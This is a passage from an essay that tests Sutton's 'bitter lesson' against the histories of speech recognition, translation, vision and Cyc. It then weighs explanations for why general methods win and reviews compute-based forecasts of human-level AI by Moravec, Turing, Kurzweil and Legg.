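Sutton's account of speech recognition departs further from the record than his other accounts. In 1971 the US defence research agency, now called DARPA, began a five-year programme to build systems that could understand connected speech from many speakers. The systems had to handle a 1,000-word vocabulary and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. According to Sutton, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract, others used statistical methods based on hidden Markov models, and the statistical methods won.

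A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of states that the listener cannot observe, such as the successive parts of a word. It assigns a probability to each step between states and to each sound a state might produce. James Baker's Dragon system, which he demonstrated at Carnegie Mellon University in April 1974, used such a model and searched every path through it. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* reports that Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong over a range of tasks. Hearsay-I, an earlier Carnegie Mellon system with separate modules for different kinds of expert knowledge, got 69% wrong but ran five to ten times faster.

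The official winner was Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy demonstrated in 1976. Like Dragon, it represented all permitted sentences in one large network, but it dropped Dragon's transition probabilities, according to *The Harpy speech recognition system*. People wrote its grammar, pronunciations and rules for how sounds change where words meet. A program then took 13 hours to compile this knowledge into a network of 15,000 nodes. When someone spoke, Harpy followed many paths through the network at once and kept only those that scored close to the best, so it typically compared only about 3% of the nodes with each piece of sound.

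Harpy misunderstood 5% of sentences, using about a tenth of the computation that the goals allowed. A rival system from the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman misunderstood 56%, but Harpy had an easier task, because its grammar allowed an average of 33 words at each point, against 196 for the rival's. Reddy's conclusion was nearly the opposite of Sutton's. He called the work one of the few examples in AI where added knowledge had made a system both faster and more accurate.

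Frederick Jelinek, who ran IBM's speech group and attended the programme's meetings but did not compete, disagreed with the official verdict. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) calls Dragon "clearly the best" of the systems but gives no figures, and the error rates that Reddy reports favour Harpy. Jelinek was also hardly neutral, since he later hired Baker. Harpy supports half of Sutton's case, because it succeeded by examining many more alternatives than its rivals could. But it did not learn its grammar or its pronunciations, and the statistical methods won only later, largely at IBM.

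IBM had entered the field for a reason that suits Sutton's argument. According to Jelinek, the company worried that computers would soon be fast enough for every existing purpose, and someone suggested that speech recognition would use up a lot of computing. His group treated the problem as one of decoding a noisy message. Given the sound A, the system looks for the words W that maximize

P(A | W) × P(W)

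The first factor is the probability that someone saying W would produce that sound, and the second is the probability that anyone would say W at all. "Their ship sailed" and "there ship sailed" sound the same, so only the second factor can tell them apart.

The group estimated P(W) with trigrams, which predict each word from the two before it, using counts from a large body of text. The 5,000-word vocabulary the group adopted around 1978 allows 125 billion triples, most of which never occur in any sample, so the system blended the trigram counts with counts of pairs and single words. By 1984 the group's recognizer, Tangora, worked in roughly real time if speakers paused between words and had first trained it on their voices.

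Jelinek's group used some linguistics, including a dictionary of pronunciations and a model of each speech sound in the context of its neighbours. Three linguists helped at the start, and one of them, Stan Petrick, promised to "just make a little grammar" for the system but never did. The group was "sure" that grammar would improve on its crude trigrams. It tried adding parts of speech, which did not help, and decision trees, which helped too little to justify the complication once the internet supplied enormous amounts of text. In 1987 the group also paid for a large collection of English sentences with grammatical analyses, which provided people's knowledge of grammar in the form of examples. It wanted quantity above all, and hired native speakers instead of linguists to do the work.

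A famous remark attributed to Jelinek, that the speech recognizer improved every time he fired a linguist, makes this history sound simpler than it was. According to *very sad news* (2010), a blog post on his death, a standard textbook gives a milder version in which a linguist leaves the group, and Jelinek said in a 2009 speech that nothing of the sort had happened.

Deep learning later displaced much of what IBM had built. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft used a deep network to score the sounds inside a hidden Markov system, and the word error rate on a test of telephone conversations fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. Later systems also dropped the hidden Markov model and the pronunciation dictionary. OpenAI's Whisper, from 2022, is a single network that learned to turn audio into text from 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings.

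### More text or a better algorithm

By 2000 statistical methods dominated language processing, but researchers usually compared them on a million words of text or less. Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft wanted to improve a grammar checker. Before trying to devise better algorithms, they tested the effect of using much more text and reported the results in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001).

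Their task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text supplies the right answers for free, because a program can hide the word and try to guess it. Banko and Brill trained four simple learners on up to a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for the problem. Averaged over ten sets of words, accuracy was still rising at a billion, by a similar amount for each tenfold increase in text. For one type of learner they give exact figures:

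| Training text | "then" or "than" | "among" or "between" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words with correct answers | 96.2% | 81.8% |
| The same, plus 100 million words that the program labelled | 97.2% | 82.7% |
| The same, plus 500 million words that the program labelled | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| 1 billion words with correct answers | 98.8% | 90.2% |

Increasing the text from a million to a billion words removed two thirds of the errors in the first column and almost half in the second. A more elaborate technique, letting three learners vote, helped when there was little text, but on the largest collections the vote was less accurate than the best single learner.

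The middle rows of the table are a reason for caution about the common reading that more data beats a better algorithm. In those rows, the program labelled extra text itself and kept the examples on which ten versions of the learner agreed. Accuracy rose slightly, then fell as the learner trained on more of its own mistakes. The extra text wasn't enough without correct labels, and Banko and Brill acknowledge that few problems supply these without human annotation. They recommended that the field put more effort into building large annotated collections and less into comparing algorithms on small ones. Data limited progress in this period at least as much as computation did, a point Sutton's essay hardly discusses.

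### Machine translation

Early translation systems relied on dictionaries and rules that linguists wrote. A French-to-English system might have a rule that moves adjectives in front of nouns, turning "le chat noir" into "the black cat". But "ancien" usually means "former" before a noun and "ancient" after it, so it needs its own rule, as do thousands of other words. In 1966 a report to the US government found no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation, and US research in the field shrank drastically.

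Jelinek's group, none of whom spoke French when they began, took up translation in 1987 and reused their speech formula almost unchanged. To translate a French sentence F, the system looks for the English sentence E that maximizes P(F | E) × P(E). The first factor measures how well E matches the French, and the second measures how natural E is as English. The group estimated the first from Canadian parliamentary proceedings, which exist in both languages.

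The reception fits Sutton's description of researchers who resent the success of computation. In 1988, a reviewer for a major conference rejected the group's first results. In comments that Jelinek quotes, the reviewer wrote that the field had universally recognized the statistical approach as mistaken by 1950, and that "the crude force of computers is not science." The method later succeeded, but the reviewer was partly right about its history. The mathematician Warren Weaver had proposed a statistical approach in 1949, when no computer could store or process a parliament's proceedings, and nothing came of it for almost forty years.

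Statistical translation systems became the standard, and Google used them for about a decade. They had many separate parts, including tables of matching phrases, a model of word order and a model of the target language, and engineers tuned the balance between them. Neural translation replaced these parts with one network that takes in the source sentence and produces the translation a piece at a time. When Google switched in 2016, it reported that human raters found 60% fewer errors on average than with the old system, on sentences from Wikipedia and news sites in several major language pairs.

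Both changes reduced how much linguistic structure people wrote down, but the systems still needed human translators' work, now as training examples instead of rules. Languages with few translated texts had less to gain from the new methods.

### Computer vision

Before 2012 the best programs for recognizing objects in photographs started from features that people had designed. A common one, SIFT, finds distinctive points in an image and describes the area around each. It divides the area into 16 squares and measures how strongly the brightness changes in eight directions within each square, producing 128 numbers. These stay nearly the same when the object turns or moves further away. The program then summarized the descriptions of all the points for a classifier, the only part of the system that had learned from labelled examples.

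An annual competition using photographs from ImageNet, a collection labelled by paid online workers, settled the matter. Programs had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories each photograph belonged to, and an error meant that all five were wrong. The winning error rate fell slightly, from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto achieved 15.3% with a neural network now known as AlexNet. The runner-up, which used hand-designed features, had an error rate of 26.2%.

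AlexNet, a convolutional network with about 60 million parameters, learned its features from the pixels. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it on 1.2 million images for five or six days, using two graphics cards made for computer games. They wrote that their experiments suggested the results would improve simply with faster cards and bigger datasets. Error rates did keep falling, to 3.6% in 2015, though that year's winners also needed a new idea, residual networks, which later raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by 600 Elo points.

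Sutton writes that vision researchers have discarded the early idea of searching for edges. They no longer program edge detectors, but AlexNet's first layer learned detectors for edges at various angles, much like those people used to design. The early researchers were right that edges matter but wrong to think that they could also work out all the later steps by hand. Krizhevsky and colleagues also supplied knowledge about the visual world through the training data. They added shifted and mirrored copies of each picture because they knew that a mirrored picture of a dog still shows a dog.

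### Where the knowledge went

In all these fields, people stopped writing down how to judge a position, pronounce a word or recognize a shape, and instead used procedures that improved with more computation or more examples. They still supplied knowledge in other ways. ImageNet's workers labeled images, and Canada's parliamentary translators provided pairs of matching sentences. Engineers built some knowledge into architectures, as with residual connections or Stockfish's quickly updated network. They also chose the objective, which is easy in chess, where the rules define a win, but harder in translation, where several answers may be equally good.

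What counts as a general method also changes over time. In 1974 the hidden Markov model was the general approach, and its critics thought it ignored everything linguists knew. By the 2010s it was the hand-designed part that neural networks replaced. Phrase-based translation also went from being the general method to being the hand-designed one. This shift makes the bitter lesson more plausible as a description of a trend, but also easier to defend, because a supporter can always label the losing method as hand-built after the fact.

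A more serious charge is that Sutton chose his cases after he knew which methods had won. They are mostly tasks with a clear measure of success and either a fast simulator or plentiful examples. His list leaves out the long periods in which general methods lost. An observer of the DARPA programme in 1976 would have concluded that compiled knowledge beats statistics, and an observer of translation in 1966 would have seen no statistical system worth discussing. Tesauro conceded in 1995 that reinforcement learning had so far had few practical successes on large real-world problems, and for years afterwards no other field produced a success to match TD-Gammon. A fairer test, which Sutton does not offer, would take every task on the programme of an AI conference from, say, 1980 and check which kind of method leads on each today.

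The charge of cherry-picking weakens the claim that the pattern holds everywhere more than the claim that it held in these fields. Games, speech, language and vision were central to AI, so Sutton didn't have to search obscure fields for examples. At least one test also came after his essay appeared in March 2019, so he could not have selected it. The chess engine Stockfish still judged positions with a handcrafted evaluation at that time. Seventeen months later, a learned network had overtaken that evaluation, although the hand-engineered search around the network is still in use.

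## Why general methods tend to win as computing gets cheaper

General methods have tended to win in games, speech, translation and vision, and Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. But cheaper computation also speeds up hand-built programs, so there must be some reason general methods gain more from it. Researchers have proposed several reasons, and more than one may apply. Each implies different conditions under which hand-built knowledge should lose, so evidence can help to distinguish them.

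### Curves that cross

Suppose a hand-built system and a general one do the same task, and C is the available computation as a multiple of the starting amount. The hand-built system has an error rate of 0.15 + 0.10·C^(−0.5), and the general one has an error rate of C^(−0.2). More computation shrinks the second term of the hand-built system's error but not the 0.15, which comes from mistakes in what people built into it.

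| Computation (C) | Hand-built error | General error | Years, if C doubles every two years | Years, if C grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 16.0% | 39.8% | 13 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 15.3% | 25.1% | 20 | 5 |
| 12,800 | 15.1% | 15.1% | 27 | 7 |
| 100,000 | 15.0% | 10.0% | 33 | 8 |

At the slower rate, the general method still makes over 60% more mistakes than its rival after twenty years, and a researcher with a five-year grant would sensibly drop it. When it catches up depends heavily on the floor, which is the error rate caused by the rival's built-in mistakes. The general method takes 27 years to catch up if the floor is 15% and 43 years if it is 5%. If the floor is zero, it never catches up.

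Branwen writes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that researchers call this pattern "the curves cross" or the "scissor effect", and cites Banko and Brill's word-choice experiments as an early case. In 2017, Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles found the same pattern in translation. A neural system performed far worse than a phrase-based one with little training data, but overtook it at about 15 million words of translated text.

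Statisticians describe the same trade-off in terms of bias and variance. Bias is error from a method's fixed assumptions, and variance is error from chance differences between samples. Suppose a forester guesses that the trees in a wood average 19 metres, when the true figure is 20. The guess has a squared error of 1, all of it bias. Individual heights have a standard deviation of 5 metres, so the average of n randomly chosen trees has an expected squared error of 25/n, all of it variance. That error is 5 with five trees, 1 with 25 trees (the same as the guess) and 0.25 with 100. Prior knowledge therefore helps most when data are scarce, and the error from a wrong fixed assumption remains however much data is collected.

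The best weighted average of the guess and the measurements has an expected squared error of 25/(n + 25), which is lower than the error of either alone for any number of trees. Finding the right weights requires some idea of how wrong foresters tend to be.

If cheaper computing is the main reason general methods win, the methods they replaced should have been the better choice with the computing power available at the time. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, though he admits he has no evidence. Restricting AlphaZero to the computation available then could test his guess. Handcrafted features still improved TD-Gammon in the early 1990s, which is some evidence for this explanation.

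### Knowledge that experts cannot state

The crossing explains why general methods win only if hand-built systems have a floor. Sutton expects one because he thinks the world is too complex for people to write down. Expert systems, which encode a specialist's judgement as if–then rules, are a test of this claim.

In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) drew nearly the opposite lesson to Sutton's, that programs must be "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor". One of his examples was PUFF, which diagnosed lung disorders from breathing tests. His Stanford group and a medical centre in San Francisco derived its 55 rules from 100 cases, working with one expert for under 50 hours. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with human diagnoses roughly 90% to 100% of the time.

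So hand-building could work well on a narrow task, but Feigenbaum also saw that experts can't state much of what they know. The gaps and contradictions in PUFF's rules sometimes surprised its own expert. Researchers called this difficulty the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. *Learning Linear Causal Models* points out that some tasks have no human expert to interview. *Knowledge Acquisition*, a page about the computer scientist Tom Gruber's work on the problem, calls the bottleneck the main reason such systems never became ubiquitous. Businesses preferred databases because tables of facts are much easier to build and maintain.

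Expert systems also had trouble outside their speciality. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observe in *Expert Systems* that a typical system focused narrowly on one task and often did not record where its knowledge stopped applying. Douglas Lenat thought the remedy was to write down common sense. In 1984 he and Mary Shepherd began Cyc, a collection of statements such as "You have to be awake to eat."

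*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) presents writing rules by hand as a temporary stage, needed because a program must have common sense before it can learn from text. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", for instance, a reader can work out who "they" are only by knowing who is likely to fear violence. Lenat argued that statistics could not settle such questions, and that books rarely state the necessary facts because everyone knows them. The plan was that about a million hand-written rules would "prime the pump", and that from the mid-1990s Cyc would learn most of the rest by reading.

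Work on Cyc was slow because each fact required others. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how the staff studied sentences such as one about leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". A reader knows that the head is the horse's, so the staff had to tell Cyc that horses have heads and barns don't. They then added that an animal normally has one head, keeps it for life and does not share it. Every such rule has exceptions. Lenat's example was the rule that people can see each other's noses but not their hearts, which is false during heart surgery.

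By 1995 the Cyc project had produced about a million rules in 100 person-years, or 10,000 per person-year. *Cyc*, Liu's obituary for the project, gives final totals of 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is 15,000 rules per person-year, so output per person rose by only half, if the two counts are comparable. Computers became thousands of times faster in the same period. According to Lenat and Marcus, larger teams mostly produced less in total. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes Liu's verdict that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came.

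Cyc's failure has other possible explanations. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that outsiders were lukewarm because the system was closed. That may explain why few people used Cyc, but not why it failed to start learning for itself. Another possible explanation is that Cyc stored its knowledge as statements of logic, which Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, describes as a very classic approach that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognized. If logic was the weak point, hand-built knowledge might still succeed in some other form. Language models are stronger evidence for Sutton's explanation than Cyc's failure is. They now resolve sentences like the one about the police, using knowledge that nobody wrote out as rules, so Lenat was wrong that learning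 had to wait for a hand-built foundation.

If this mechanism is right, hand-built methods should keep their lead wherever people can state the relevant knowledge completely. Nielsen's examples fit this prediction. Pocket calculators don't use trained neural networks, and better algorithms based on human understanding have contributed far more than faster chips to factoring large numbers. He quotes Danilo Rezende, a DeepMind researcher, who thinks the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

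### Why huge networks do more than memorize

By the classical bias-variance tradeoff, a very flexible learner should have very high variance. A network with more parameters than training examples can fit all the noise in its data, and according to a standard textbook, a model with no training error will typically generalize poorly. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that image networks could perfectly memorize pictures with random labels, yet the same kind of network generalized well when the labels were real.

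General methods tend to win partly because of a pattern called double descent, in which a model's error on new data falls, rises, and then falls again as the model gains parameters. Error peaks when the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly. For example, a straight line has two parameters, so two points determine it. If the true value is always about 1, but noisy measurements give 1.0 at x = 1.00 and 1.1 at x = 1.01, the line through them predicts 11 at x = 2. With more parameters than points, infinitely many curves fit the data, and the predictions depend on which curves training favours. If it favours simple ones, adding parameters can reduce the error.

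*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that none of this is peculiar to neural networks. Physicists described double descent in 1989, and it also occurs in linear models. Wilson explains it with what he calls soft inductive biases. A soft bias prefers some solutions but allows all of them, so enough data can overrule it, whereas a hard bias such as convolution forbids some solutions.

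Wilson's main example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the power of x. If the penalty doubles with each power, a coefficient of 1 adds 4 to the penalty on x² and 32,768 on x¹⁵. The model therefore uses high powers only when they improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. In his tests on three problems, a 15th-order polynomial with such a penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized 15th-order polynomial, whatever the amount of data. Like the forester's weighted average, it benefited from a prior on small samples without having a floor on its error on large ones.

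The same holds for knowledge about symmetry. In work that Wilson describes, networks with a soft preference for rotational symmetry often matched networks with the symmetry built in when the data were exactly symmetric. When the symmetry was only approximate, the networks with the soft preference did much better. This suggests that built-in knowledge often causes problems because it is rigid, which is a milder conclusion than Sutton's.

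An old theorem shows why the number of parameters can be a poor guide to overfitting. Before seeing the data, give each possible model a probability P. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Suppose P roughly halves with every bit in the model's compressed file. With a million examples and δ = 0.01, a model that compresses to 10,000 bits has a true error at most about 6 percentage points above its training error. At 100,000 bits, the gap is at most 19 points. The formula does not include the number of parameters. Researchers used a bound of this kind to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters had an error below 16.6% on a standard image test.

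The theorem does not explain why training finds compressible models, or why, as Wilson reports, larger networks often compress to smaller files after training. He suspects that simple solutions take up a larger share of the possible parameter settings as a network grows. In one experiment, researchers drew parameters at random until a network fit its data, and it generalized about as well as a trained one. This supports Wilson's idea because the training algorithm played no part, but he still calls the question open.

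Branwen pictures a large network as a crowd of small sub-models. Many of them overfit, but in different ways, so their errors average out and the network favors simple solutions. Superficial sub-models learn fastest, and only large and varied data expose their flaws. For example, game-playing agents trained on a few hundred levels of a video game learned each level separately, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with new ones. This shows that varied data matter, but it doesn't test whether the errors of sub-models average out inside a network.

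Wilson notes that language models often do not have more parameters than data, so double descent may have little to do with their success. Branwen's later essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) proposes training much larger networks on small, diverse datasets. The proposal rests on a theory, which Branwen rates "unlikely", that brains generalize well because they have so many spare parameters.

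### The no-free-lunch theorem

A preference for simple solutions helps only if simple solutions tend to be correct. In 1996 David Wolpert proved that every learner gets exactly 50% of unseen examples right when averaged over all possible ways of labelling examples with 0 or 1. Suppose there are three objects and a learner has seen the labels of two. Of the possible labellings that agree with those two, half give the third object a 0 and half a 1, so no strategy does better on average than random guessing. People often cite this "no-free-lunch" theorem to argue that each problem needs its own specially designed learner.

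Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the theorem averages over the wrong problems. They measure a dataset's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Almost all possible datasets are close to random noise, and at most one bit string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Real datasets compress far more than that, so they are unlike random draws.

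Their experiments suggest that neural networks share a bias toward simple patterns, even on tasks they weren't designed for. They turned tables of data, on subjects such as flight delays, into images with one pixel per column and gave them to a convolutional network. The network generalized well even though its built-in assumptions about neighbouring pixels didn't fit these images. GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and this bias was stronger in its larger versions. Even an untrained GPT-2, with random parameters, was biased toward repetitive sequences.

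The reply refutes the objection to general methods based on the theorem, but it does not show that a general learner needs as little data as one with the right assumptions built in. Goldblum and colleagues also acknowledge that Transformers fail at some simple problems with recursive structure, so the solutions Transformers tend to learn are not always the ones that are simple to program.

This argument depends on the world being simple, which is in some tension with Sutton's view that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex". Both can be right if real data are much more orderly than noise but still contain far more structure than a team like Cyc's could write down.

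### Commitment to hand-built parts

The complexity of hand-built systems and researchers' attachment to them, both of which Sutton mentions, could keep a field using those systems after general methods have begun to outperform them.

Cyc shows how the complication builds up. Its designers wanted a logical language as expressive as English, but a general theorem prover was far too slow in such a language. They added special-purpose reasoners, such as one for applying the quadratic formula and another for balancing chemical equations. When a new application ran too slowly, they asked human experts about their shortcuts and often wrote another reasoner. Cyc had 20 reasoners in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. Lenat eventually noticed that the general prover had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and switched it off. By then a faster computer could do little for Cyc's one general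 method. Lenat and Marcus still present the special-purpose reasoners as a success, because they let Cyc construct hundred-step arguments in seconds.

The evidence on researchers' attachment to their methods is mixed. Cyc's team replaced its original knowledge representation and abandoned numerical certainty scores, and Lenat wrote that builders must not shrink from fundamental changes. Yet the team kept writing rules by hand for decades after learning was supposed to take over.

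If hand-built methods fall behind because teams are committed to them, newcomers should outperform established teams that have the same knowledge and equipment, and systems with separable parts should suffer least. Stockfish fits the second prediction, because its developers could replace the evaluation function and keep the search. But commitment can only delay a change of method, so it cannot explain why the general method was better.

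### The hardware lottery

The remaining explanation is that general methods may win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for any case in which a research idea wins this way.

Neural networks are her main example. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors handle instructions largely one after another and fetch data through a narrow channel. Training a network consists mainly of multiplying large matrices, and huge numbers of these operations can run at the same time. GPUs, developed for graphics, happened to be good at this. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

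Symbolic AI had a similar advantage. LISP and Prolog, the field's standard programming languages until the mid-1990s, were well suited to logical rules but awkward for neural networks. Hooker thinks today's chips may be holding back other ideas. Capsule networks, which were designed to handle rotated objects better, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips specialized for matrix multiplication. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers mostly build for methods that already have customers.

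The effect on timing could be large. Suppose, in the invented example, that the general method suits the new chips, so its computation grows fourfold a year, while the hand-built system's still doubles every two years. The general method then takes the lead after about six years. If its computation also doubled only every two years, it would take 27 years.

Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how well a neglected idea would have worked on different hardware. The best test would be to build chips or software for such ideas and see whether they catch up. An easier check is to compare methods by the number of operations they need, which removes the advantage of a faster chip.

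Some of the historical cases limit what the hardware lottery can explain. IBM's statistical speech recognizers and TD-Gammon succeeded before anyone trained networks on GPUs, and the neural network in Stockfish runs on an ordinary CPU. The hardware lottery therefore better explains why and when deep networks beat other general methods than why general methods beat hand-built knowledge.

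## Forecasts that raw computing power would bring machine intelligence

If general methods work best once computation is cheap enough, its price might also indicate when machines will match people. Long before large language models existed, several forecasters estimated how much computing the brain does and extrapolated the price of computing to predict when that much would become affordable. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did the most detailed calculation.

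### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts with the retina, because neuroscientists understand it unusually well and robot-vision programs do similar work. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each signals edges or movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so a computer needs a billion instructions a second to match the retina, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large. If the rest of it computes as densely as the retina, matching it takes

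1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second were equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. The check is weak because he had no independent evidence for that fraction, and a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

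Moravec set the price at $1,000 because he reasoned that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when people were plentiful. Computers used in AI research had reached about 500 MIPS by 1998, so they needed to become 200,000 times faster, which takes 17.6 doublings. Computer performance was then doubling every year, which would close the gap in 2016. The 1980s rate of doubling every 18 months would close it in 2024, and the earlier rate of every two years would close it in 2033. Moravec predicted that it would close in the 2020s.

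### Raw power and the lost decades

Moravec had been making this case since he was a graduate student at Stanford. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976), he compared AI to early aviation, when inventors struggled with clever wings because their engines were too weak. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. He estimated that the brain had about a million times the power of a PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, and that in ten years a million dollars would buy that much computing power. By his later figures, a workstation roughly as fast as a PDP-10 cost $10,000 in the mid-1980s, so a million dollars would have bought the power of about a hundred PDP-10s, not a million.

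His adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that even a billion times more computing power would guarantee human-level intelligence with the ideas of the day. He thought existing computers could achieve it if people programmed them well enough, though he accepted that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

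McCarthy also argued that if brute force could solve vision, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it slowly. On Moravec's numbers, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and he had already used several times that much computer time. This objection works well against a program that someone already knows how to write but is much weaker against one that has to learn, since at 44 hours a picture, one pass through a million training pictures would take about 5,000 years. In his essay, Moravec had made the related point that more computing power would let researchers compare competing schemes by experiment.

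By 1998 he also attributed AI's disappointing history to a lack of computing power. From 1960 to 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS, so the field "marked time". Budgets were tight and the number of research groups grew, so laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. A 1-MIPS Vax cost $100,000 in the early 1980s, and a personal computer of the same speed cost $1,000 in 1990. After that, the power available to each AI program doubled every year.

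This account anticipates part of the bitter lesson. Moravec observed that hand-crafted programs got the best results at 1 MIPS, but that at 100 MIPS programs had so many parameters that learning adjusted them better than people could. Programs for reading printed text used hand-built detectors for parts of letters when computers ran at 10 MIPS, and learned unusual typefaces from examples once computers passed 100 MIPS.

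The economist Robin Hanson (1998) questioned the evidence in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. He pointed out that progress had followed computer speed in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided these areas because they looked limited by processing power, and worked instead on problems that seemed limited by knowledge, where faster machines might not help. Hanson also asked whether, by Moravec's logic, funders should fire most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

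Moravec answered with a small model in which the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations reach human-level AI in year 20. With the same budget, 125 researchers would each have eight times as much computing and could finish in year 17, and ten with supercomputers could finish in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, and so conceded that discoveries can also be a bottleneck. Hanson noted that the model included no estimate of how many trials were needed.

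### Turing, Kurzweil and Legg

Half a century earlier, Turing (1950) had made a forecast based on storage. He cited estimates of the brain's capacity from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, favoured the low end, and thought 10⁹ bits would be enough for his imitation game. In this game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

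Turing did not think faster machines were necessary, and called the problem "mainly one of programming". He wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate for fifty years could produce the required 10⁹ digits. Because this seemed slow, he suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure for the brain, 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023, and one cent to buy it around 2037. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he predicted that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029 and that the singularity, a radical transformation driven by machine intelligence, would come in 2045. By then, $1,000 would buy as much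 computing power as all human brains together. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) compared brains with computers in a similar way and argued that superhuman AI would arrive by about 2033.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, published his forecast in a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. His most likely year for roughly human-level AI was 2025, his average was 2028, and he put a 90% chance on it arriving between 2018 and 2036. In the comments, Carl Shulman objected that with such a narrow range, Legg should explain why other well-informed people disagreed.

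Legg's reasoning was closer to the weak scaling hypothesis than Moravec's was. He thought computing power would probably no longer be the obstacle, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. More power would help them search and let them use less efficient algorithms. He guessed that within ten years, neural networks and related learning methods would be able to do the job of the brain's cortex, as part of a system that also used reinforcement learning.

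### What neural-network researchers expected

Moravec's calculation did not depend on any particular kind of program. In the 1998 exchange, he wrote that more specialized ways of organizing control and learning seemed much better for robots than neural nets. The idea that large enough networks would become intelligent came from connectionism, as early neural-network research was called. *The Scaling Hypothesis* attributes it to only a few of the field's pioneers.

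Some early expectations were extravagant. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple learning network, to lead to machines that could walk, talk and be conscious. Geoffrey Hinton later said that neural networks disappointed in the 1980s partly because datasets were thousands of times too small and computers millions of times too slow. He also blamed two mistakes that more data and computing power would not have fixed: poor starting values for the parameters and the wrong function inside each unit.

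By 2010, Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland had direct evidence that more computing power helped. Dan Cireşan, Schmidhuber and colleagues used an old training method and a plain network to set a record for recognizing handwritten digits, with an error rate of 0.35%. They credited the result to many large layers, numerous distorted copies of the training images, and graphics cards.

Ilya Sutskever went further in a 2014 conference talk, a year before he co-founded OpenAI, and said that a very big network trained on a big dataset was guaranteed to succeed. Like Moravec, he argued from the brain, but his argument relied on the number of steps the brain takes, and it specified what to build. Neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, he reasoned, so whatever a person can do in a tenth of a second takes at most ten steps in sequence, and a large ten-layer network should be able to do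 it.

### How the forecasts fared

| Forecast | Due | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: machines do well at the imitation game | About 2000 | About 25 years late |
| Moravec, 1976: the brain's power for $1 million | About 1986 | Short by a factor of about 10,000 |
| Moravec, 1998: 10¹⁴ instructions a second for $1,000 | 2020s | Roughly met in 2022 |
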